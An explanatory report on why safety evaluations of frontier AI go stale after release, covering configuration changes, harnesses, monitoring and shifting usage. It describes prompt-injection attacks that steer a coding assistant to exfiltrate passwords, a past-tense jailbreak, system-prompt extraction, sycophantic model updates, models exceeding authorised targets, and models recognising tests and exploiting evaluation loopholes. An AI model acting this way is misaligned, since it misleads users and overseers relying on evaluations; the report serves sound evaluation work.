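# Keeping safety evaluations of frontier AI valid after deployment

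## What a safety evaluation claims, and why the claim has a date

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write text and software, answer questions across most fields, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what such a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers, governments and independent testers use the results to judge the risk of deploying it. Much of this testing happens shortly before release. Afterward, the system keeps changing, people find untested uses for it, and the tests become less able to distinguish safer systems from more dangerous ones. The published result doesn't change, so it can stop being true of the system in use without anyone noticing.

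Which AI systems count as "frontier" changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 independent experts helped to shape, defines frontier AI as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. Last year's frontier system may no longer meet that definition, but many people still use it, and its old test results are still the evidence for its safety.

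### What evaluators test for

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure abilities that would be dangerous if someone misused the system or no one could control it, such as breaking into a computer network or coaching a novice through growing a pathogen. Propensity evaluations measure how a system tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it flatters users into error or cheats at a task. Safeguard evaluations measure how well protections such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs keep users from reaching dangerous abilities.

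Capability tests and safeguard tests often examine different versions of the same model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places capability tests after a model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds guardrails, because the model is usually most capable then. Safeguard tests come once the guardrails are in place. The capability figure in a release document may therefore describe a version that customers never use. Developers test that version deliberately, because they need the upper bound to know how strong the protections must be. The taxonomy has no separate entry for propensity, but it has one for uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts a risky task with the AI and a control group attempts it with, for instance, web search alone.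 The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the AI adds.

Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. Testers may rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, give it tools, let it compute for longer, or remove its refusals. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that testers did too little of this, and the score alone doesn't show which. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the government testing body's first year of work, acknowledges that the Institute's methods need much more work before it could claim to elicit as much ability as a well-motivated actor could. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they score, so the Institute uses separate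 tasks for tuning and testing.

A finding that a model "cannot" do something means that the evaluation team did not get the model to do it with the methods and time they had. After release, far more people use the model, and some of them have months to try.

### How results feed a release decision

Developers use thresholds to connect evaluation results to decisions. A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of commitments to add certain protections or hold a release if tests show a certain ability. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarised it in February 2026, has a "High" tier for systems that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, which calls for safeguards and security controls. If a system could open unprecedented pathways, it falls in the "Critical" tier, and further development halts until the controls meet a stricter standard. Some frameworks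 also refer to a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Inconclusive evidence can still affect decisions. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or because the model had triggered an early-warning test.

Time limits what goes into the decision. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result triggers a second tier with manual work, and a large jump in ability triggers a third, with full expert red-teaming (specialists attack the system to find its flaws) and sometimes uplift studies, which can take several weeks. These tiers were an ideal the Institute was working towards when it wrote. They show roughly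 how much time and work it takes to repeat a test, which matters for any plan to retest a system every time it changes.

### The model and the deployed system

People talk about testing a model, but they release a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous and inconsistent. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure those numbers sit in), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A Chinese court had to draw this line in a case over an app called AlienChat. It convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and placed the fault with them because components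 they had added at the system level had elicited the behaviour from the underlying model.

A deployed system is the model together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, memory, permissions and safeguards, as people actually use it. Its configuration is the exact version of each part at the time of a test. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for tying test evidence to deployment decisions, also includes retrieval sources, workflow and operating context. Srivastava points out that a model with a good benchmark score can still be connected to a tool that moves money and to an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method empirically, but the case for testing the whole configuration does not depend on the method.

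*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change with the scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it a task and handles its answers. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds moved the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into pieces for separate model calls and then combines the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when splitting questions, so most of the calls handling the pieces were answering a different kind of question from the one on the benchmark. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended format shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats need different scoring methods, so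 those shifts come from the measurement and are not evidence that the model itself became more or less safe.

The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Perhaps most changes to a configuration are harmless, but the averages hide movements in opposite directions. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Nobody could have predicted from the pooled figure alone which model would go which way. The four benchmarks also cover fairly mild properties (bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal), so it remains open how far dangerous capabilities shift with the scaffold. However, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of frontier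 systems depend on context, prompting, tool integrations and interactions with downstream systems.

### A result from January

Every evaluation result is a claim about how a particular configuration performed when tested in a particular way, with particular elicitation. An invented example shows how much detail such a claim contains.

Suppose a company builds a coding assistant. In January the assistant can read and edit the files in a customer's project and run programs in a sealed environment. It has no internet access, and it forgets everything when a session ends. The safety team worries that an attacker will hide an instruction in a project file telling the assistant to collect the passwords in the folder and send them to an outside address. The team plants such instructions in 300 test projects. The assistant never tries to obey them, and the company releases it.

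With no failures in 300 independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. If customers' projects expose the assistant to 10,000 hidden instructions a month, about 100 could succeed without contradicting the test result. The 1% limit applies only if the planted instructions resemble real ones, and the test cannot show whether they do.

To release the assistant, the company has to extend the result from 300 projects to every project, from the attacks its own team thought of to those that real attackers will try, and from January to however long the product stays on sale. This is reasonable, since a company that refused to go beyond its test conditions would never release anything. But the extension rests on assumptions, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues for stating them explicitly, so that an evaluation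 centres on the claim someone wants to make and how the evidence bears on it.

By June the assistant can browse the web, and it keeps notes on each customer between sessions. The model's parameters are the same ones the team tested, but hidden instructions can now reach the assistant from any page it reads, and it now has a way to send the passwords out. An instruction it reads on Monday can also sit in its notes and take effect on Thursday, in a project with nothing suspicious in it. The January test contained no such cases because they were impossible then. "None in 300" is still an accurate record of what happened that month, but it is poor evidence about June. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule that earlier findings become incomplete when a deployment acquires new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation.

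### How a result goes stale

An evaluation is stale when its result no longer supports the claim someone used it for, because the system, its users, its surroundings or the test has changed. The claim may still be true. The June assistant may well be as safe as the January one, but the company no longer has grounds for thinking so.

The most obvious reason a safety evaluation goes out of date is that the system changes. Some changes, such as added web access or memory, are easy to notice because the company announces them, but others are harder to spot. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that frontier models are updated continuously between major releases, and argues that without controlled changes and repeated tests, evidence for one version guarantees nothing about the next. A list of releases may not capture every change either. *Reliability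 of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose performance changed outside its recorded production releases. Repeating the original test can also miss a change that matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models given extra training to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who reran only the benchmarks would have seen little sign of the problem.

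A result can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change. The coding assistant's first customers might be programmers who read every change it proposes, while later customers might be office staff who accept whatever it suggests. Attackers also learn new methods. Researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Once a method like that spreads, a safeguard score from the month before overstates the protection. The AI Security Institute lists such outside discoveries and new software for building agents among the reasons to test again.

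The test itself can also become outdated. Once many models score near the top of a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer separates them. If the 300 planted projects end up in the training data of the assistant's next model, a pass may show only that the model has seen the answers. Graders, whether people or models, also change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) observes that a stricter judge may assign higher risk to an unchanged system, while a judge adapted to the system's own outputs may become more permissive. Scores from different months can therefore differ or agree for reasons unrelated to safety.

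A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the coding assistant recognises that an instruction was planted, its refusal shows only how it behaves in tests. The result may therefore have been weak support for the release even on the day the team obtained it.

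How long a result stays valid depends on the system. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that the evidence for a stable classifier in an unchanging environment may hold for years, while an agentic system in a shifting market may need recertification within weeks. If that is even roughly right, a single expiry period for all AI systems would be far too long for some and needlessly short for others.

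### Why testing came to centre on release

In July 2023 many leading AI companies committed to six safety measures, which the UK government later included among nine "emerging processes" for frontier AI safety. The nine included model evaluations and red teaming, as well as setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause development or deployment if the matching protections were missing. The organization now called the AI Security Institute began building its testing team in November 2023 and later tested several models before their release. The Frontier Model Forum limited its taxonomy to pre-deployment tests. Its later report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), discussed the timing of assessments during development, before launch and in early controlled deployments. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

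The emphasis on testing before release was sensible, because a developer can then still withhold a model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who can use it. A fix made after release disrupts everyone who relies on the product. The early documents also considered what happens after release. The AI Security Institute called an independent evaluation a "snapshot", declined to treat it as a certificate, and listed events that warrant a new test, including a major model update, the addition of web search and further training for a special domain. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommended repeating safeguard tests when a developer adds a tool or trains the model further. But the Institute described testing throughout a system's life as a more sophisticated approach than the one it had at the time. Advice to test again does little unless someone is responsible for noticing the change and acting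 on it.

Keeping a result current starts with finding what has changed, first in the system and then in its users, its surroundings and the tests. The next step is to fix in advance the conditions under which a result expires, which company policies and laws can make binding. After release, monitoring shows what the system does in use, and developers can compare that record with their pre-release forecasts. Adaptive management, a method ecologists built for acting and learning in this way, uses monitored outcomes to choose between rival written models and change the next decision. Evaluations and safeguards can be revised in the same way. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates all of these steps because it can distort the figures they depend on.

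## Finding what has changed in the system since it was tested

To know in June whether a January test result still holds, you have to find out what has changed in the system since then. This is hard because different people control different parts of the system, and often nobody has a full list of the changes. The developer trains the model's weights and usually runs the safeguards. A company that builds a product on the model writes the system prompt and connects the tools, and users add to the memory as they use the product.

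Even someone with good records may not be able to tell what an update did. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where an expert can't explain why an updated model gives a different output from its previous version for the same input. Perhaps nobody logged the relevant information, or it is in documents the user can't access or has no time to read. Announcing every change would overwhelm people with trivial ones, so somebody has to select the changes that matter, and it is easy to select the wrong ones.

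### Weights

How well a test result applies to new weights depends on how much the model's behaviour has changed, and developers can misjudge that change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such misjudgement in unusual detail.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

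Before launch, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who talk with each model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their comments against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

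OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, in which the developer scores the model's replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team that approves changes one at a time can therefore still release a bad combination.

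By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. So within a week ChatGPT ran the old model, the new one, the new one with a patched prompt, and the old one again. A test of "GPT-4o" from those days is hard to interpret unless we know the hour it was run.

OpenAI then promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. The new tests should catch sycophancy next time but won't catch other traits that nobody thought to measure, so the promise to take testers' unease more seriously may matter more. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively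 announced this one because it expected users to notice little change.

### Checkpoints under one name

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and several may share a product name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It couldn't finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment.

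AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance would give it a lead at least this large on The Last Ones nearly one time in five, even if the two checkpoints were equally able. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

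Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version, which partners in the Project Glasswing programme received. A score reported only under the name "Mythos Preview" could belong to either. An outside tester can tell which checkpoint the developer served only if the developer shares an identifier.

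### Instructions

A system prompt is plain text, and an employee can change it in minutes. If the new prompt instructs the model to behave differently, a test run with the old prompt no longer shows how the product behaves, even though the weights are the same.

This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In February, users saw that someone had added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that users could see the line because xAI left the prompt public, and that the company removed the line after they complained. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

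On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or video games. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its code review, and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and stop employees from editing them without review.

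Neither measure prevented the July incident. Late on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, which added a set of old instructions to what Grok received. Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation, which says that xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the harmful lines. These included one about matching the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Rerunning every test on the language model alone would therefore not have found the problem.

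Publishing the prompts didn't help much either. Willison pointed out in a weblog post, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that a line xAI blamed for the July posts had never appeared in the published history, though an earlier change had. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had publicly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". An outsider watching the published file would have seen that line but missed the ones added on 7 July. Because the two changes were so close together, outsiders also couldn't check xAI's view of which one caused the posts. An evaluator needs the full text that reaches the model, including anything other code adds to it.

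### The software around the model

Benchmark organisations often call the scaffold a harness. Most of the scaffolds in Gringras's experiments barely changed the pooled safety scores, but the experiments mostly used short questions. On long tasks, the scaffold also determines what a model remembers from earlier steps and can have a very large effect.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026 its maker, ARC Prize, published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests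 and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

The two headline runs used different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The difference between harnesses also confused people who reported the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

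ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but a company that tests for them in a plain harness and then sells the model inside a better one has the same problem, and its tests will probably underestimate them. Whoever runs the product can see which harness it uses, but customers usually can't.

### More ability from the same weights

People keep improving elicitation after a model's release, for example by building better harnesses. This can make a capability result out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

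OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's engineers retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a running summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this result. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its coding product already used these settings, so the lower score came from a configuration that many customers never used.

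Computing time has a similar effect. AISI limits its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The limit keeps results comparable over the years but, as AISI says, makes them understate what models can do. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI lifted the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. In the network simulations, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

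Evaluators should report the budget and harness used for each capability result. A developer needs both tests with a fixed, modest set-up, which are good for following a trend, and tests with the best available set-up, which are better for judging danger. The developer should repeat the stronger test as elicitation improves.

### Tools, permissions and safeguards

A new tool can make new harms possible, as web access did for the coding assistant. It can also make a model better at work it was already doing. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, with a sandbox where it could run its own code, and Astra wrote separate software for each game. In one maze game it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize advises treating such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A test without code execution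 is weak evidence of what the same model will do with it.

A change in permissions is easier to overlook than a new tool, because the list of tools stays the same. An assistant that could read one folder in January may be able to read the whole company's files in June, so a successful attack could do far more harm. The model's developer may never learn of the change, because the customer's administrator can grant the access.

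Safeguards change too, as developers respond to new ways of getting around them. A safeguard score applies to the filters and thresholds in place when the testers ran their attacks. The protection may be weaker than the score suggests if the developer has since loosened a filter that blocked too many harmless requests, or stronger if the developer has tightened one.

Comparisons between models can mislead when the models were tested with different safeguards. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't state in the comparison whether Astra had safeguards. If it did and Sol didn't, the safeguards may explain some of the difference. OpenAI can check this in its records, but an outsider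 usually sees only that a request failed, and can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

### Memory, and systems that learn during use

Memory gives each user a slightly different system. OpenAI said users' stored memories had in some cases made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Testers who begin every trial with an empty memory would miss such cases. The company that runs the product can inspect stored memories, subject to users' privacy, and users can often see part of what is stored about them. Outside testers can see only the memories of accounts they set up themselves.

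Researchers have written little about how evidence on systems of this kind goes out of date. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern and found 14 on whether a result stays valid over time, against 105 on behaviour. A single reviewer chose the papers, and the counts don't measure quality, but the gap is wide.

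Unlike memory, learning during use would change the model's weights. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how this would affect testing. Today a developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it. Because the model is frozen, testers can say they examined the same one that customers will use. In continual learning, the weights keep changing as people accept, reject or correct the system's answers, so the weights in the sixth month differ from those in the first, even though nobody decided to release an update.

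Suppose a coding assistant learns from its users in this way. Many people who argue with its refusals have legitimate reasons, so it may gradually learn that giving in satisfies users. Its original refusal score would then be wrong, even though nobody attacked it. It could also get better at finding security flaws by talking to honest security researchers. Developers can easily delete a harmful document from the assistant's memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful lesson from its weights. Further learning can also weaken the assistant's refusals, because they depend on those same weights.

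Frequent testing would help, but only if the system doesn't learn from the tests. A developer could freeze a copy, test it and throw it away. The result would apply only to the system as it was when copied, because the live version would keep changing. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state before it must be tested again, but says that none of its proposals is fully developed. Drift is hard to measure because the size of a change in the weights may not reflect how much the change matters. Oxford AIGI also said that, as of January 2026, continual learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models.

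### A procedure for catching changes

When a system's weights are fixed, the company running the product can find most changes with fairly ordinary record-keeping. It starts by writing down the system's configuration on the day of the test.

| Part | What to record | Who can normally see a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint identifier and numerical precision | Developer |
| System prompt | The complete text that reaches the model | Product company; users, if it publishes the text |
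| Tools and permissions | Version of each tool and everything it can reach | Product company and the customer's administrators |
| Memory | Stored contents, and the rules for adding and deleting them | Product company; users in part |
| Surrounding software | Handling of past steps, token limit, reasoning effort | Product company |
| Safeguards | Version and threshold of each filter | Whoever runs the filter, often the developer |

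Later the company records the same things again and compares the two lists. For each difference, it should ask which claims relied on the old value. For example, a new interface colour affects no claims, but permission to send email affects every claim about data theft. The company then needs to test all the changes together, because the faults in GPT-4o came from a combination of changes. Rules fixed in advance should decide which differences require a full new evaluation.

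The lists will miss anything nobody recorded, as xAI's published prompts did in July, so the company should also rerun a small, fixed set of tests on the live product at regular intervals, with the same settings. It should run the set several times at the start to learn how much the results normally vary between runs.

Suppose that after the invented coding assistant passes its January test, an unannounced change raises its true failure rate to 2%. If the company runs 50 planted instructions every night, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, on the first night and about 95% after three nights, or 150 trials. These figures depend on the same assumptions as the 1% limit from January. If the company reuses the same 50 instructions, it may learn only about those 50, so it should keep some fixed for comparison and draw new ones for the rest. Repeated runs will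 not reveal sycophancy if the set contains no questions about it.

### What an outsider can detect

Many people who rely on a model can only send it requests through an API, an interface between programs, and they have worried about unannounced changes for years. In 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a paper on measuring shifts in machine-learning APIs, and in 2023 they published one on how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) cites both papers and offers a test for auditing relays, which are intermediaries that pass requests on to a model.

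An outsider can rerun a fixed test set, as the company can, but checking token probabilities is a cheaper way to find out whether anything has changed. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of some of these probabilities, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to detect changes in the model. The values vary slightly even when the model is the same, so the method uses simple statistics to separate a real change from noise. It can detect a single step of further training, and a prompt of one token works almost as well as a longer one. According to the paper, earlier methods cost so much that third parties left most APIs unmonitored.

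*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem as testing whether a model's initial parameters, θ₀, equal its parameters at a later check, θ₁, with few false alarms, few missed changes and few requests. Its theory represents a change as θ₁ = θ₀ + εh, where h is the direction in which the parameters moved and ε is the distance. In practice, the method is meant to detect changes of any origin, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to reduce computation.

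Such a detector can't show which of these happened or whether the system became more dangerous, because a change with a small ε could remove a refusal and one with a large ε could leave safety unaffected. The outsider can sensibly use it as an alarm, running the more expensive safety tests when it detects a change.

Some outsiders try to read the system prompt by tricking the model into repeating it. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the prompts from before and after the rollback. This method is unreliable because a model can produce text that only looks like its instructions. The evidence in Willison's post on Grok is also uncertain. He first relayed a report that one version was hiding its prompt, then added that a display fault might explain what users had seen.

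The system behind an API may also differ from the one most people use. xAI said that the July fault affected no other service built on its Grok models, so someone monitoring those models through the API would probably have seen nothing while the bot on X was praising Hitler. During an A/B test or a gradual rollout, two customers can get different versions at the same time. Someone who can send only a few hundred requests can't reliably detect rare failures. An outsider also can't see a stronger checkpoint that the developer hasn't released, or how the model behaves with its safeguards off, and has to rely on what the developer records and is willing to share about them.

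## Finding what has changed in users, surroundings and the tests

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant compares its records in June and finds that the weights, prompt, tools and safeguards are the same ones it tested in January. Even so, the January result may no longer support the company's claim about harm to customers, because that harm also depends on who uses the assistant, what they ask it to do, how carefully they check its work, and what else could stop a mistake from doing damage.

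The expected number of failures in a month is

N × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

where N is the number of times people use the system, each w is the share of one kind of use, and each p is the failure rate for that kind. A safety evaluation estimates the p's, usually for the kinds of use its designers thought of. Users determine N and the w's. With five times as many customers and the same failure rate, the 100 successful attacks a month that the January result left room for become about 500.

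### More users, doing different things

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied usage records from Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it grew fastest outside software development, the field OpenAI originally designed the tool for. Many of the new users are presumably worse than earlier users at spotting a bad change to a program.

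Chatbots have also reached people who avoided them at first. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), a set of survey tables, puts the share of American adults who use ChatGPT at 18% in 2023, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Among people over 65, the share rose from 4% to 10% to 19%. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may partly explain that year's increase, but the wording was the same in 2023 and 2025.

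The mix of user requests has also changed. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer plans. A shift like this could affect safety even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 10 of every 100,000 replies about work and 100 of every 100,000 replies about personal matters. The shift would raise its overall rate of harmful advice by about a third, from about 54 to about 71 per 100,000 replies.

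Watching who signs up probably isn't enough for a company to catch such shifts. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken*, a Dutch summary of a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that the share of non-work conversations rose from 53% to 73% in a year because existing users changed what they did, rather than because different people arrived.

Work requests have also become more varied. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* describes OpenAI figures for 74 countries, in which the ten most common work activities made up 56.0% of work messages on average in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A test set built from the most common tasks therefore covers a little less of real use than it did. Work's share of use on consumer plans has also fallen, but the figures leave out Codex and enterprise accounts. The fall doesn't necessarily mean people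 are giving AI less work, because some of that work may have moved to tools that can do more damage.

### Delegation and reliance

Johnston and colleagues also found that people were delegating bigger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point.

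People supervise agents less closely as they give them more work. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case, since they build these agents and have more access to them than almost anyone. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures, says agent work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. So a researcher who once had four hours of agent work to check each day now has about 46. Nobody can read all of that, so a test in which a person reviews every step would reproduce a kind of supervision that has largely disappeared.

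People can also come to rely on a system more without using it more. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, point out that a model's output may be one piece of evidence among many or a draft decision that a person confirms or revises. Doctors might start by treating the output as one piece of evidence, then gradually come to treat it as a draft decision as they get used to the model being right. More of the model's errors would then reach patients, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

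To notice a change in how doctors use a diagnostic model, a hospital needs records of what they do. *The AI Evaluability Gap* compares two hospitals that use the same model and both report 94% accuracy. Only the first logs every case in which a clinician overrules the model. If clinicians there overrule it less often while accuracy stays flat, the hospital can ask whether they have stopped checking its output. The second hospital would miss the same change because it tracks only accuracy.

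Longer conversations raise the risk per user because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation of 200 replies has about a 2% chance of containing a harmful one. The chance could be higher if the model's behaviour gets worse as the conversation goes on, which a test made of single questions can't detect. Counts of messages by topic don't show how long conversations are, so a developer has to measure length separately.

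### Misusers learn from each other

Safeguard tests usually report how often attacks succeed. Applying that rate to the public more or less assumes that each attacker starts from scratch, but attackers talk to each other. Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a filter, each with a 1% chance of finding a way. About ten succeed. One of them posts the method, and it works half the time for anyone who copies it. Now about 500 of the 1,000 can get past the same filter.

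Honest users also share what works. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complicated jobs. Sharing lowers the expertise that each new person needs, whether the job is an expense report or an attack. Studies that sort messages by topic won't measure how quickly methods spread among misusers, who also have reason to hide it. A developer that wants its safeguard score to stay current should look for methods in circulation and test those, because its own testers' average success is a poor guide to how well a widely copied attack works.

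### Surroundings

Even if the same people use the same system in the same way, a failure may do more or less damage than it did a year ago, because the damage depends on things outside the system.

Changes in connected services can alter what an assistant is able to do. An assistant that can browse the web can gain new abilities when websites change what they accept. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, thezvi describes commerce by AI agents as "rising rapidly". If a shop that used to require a person at the checkout begins taking orders from agents, an assistant with a browser and a saved card can spend money there. The assistant's tools and permissions are the same, so the company's record of its configuration shows no change.

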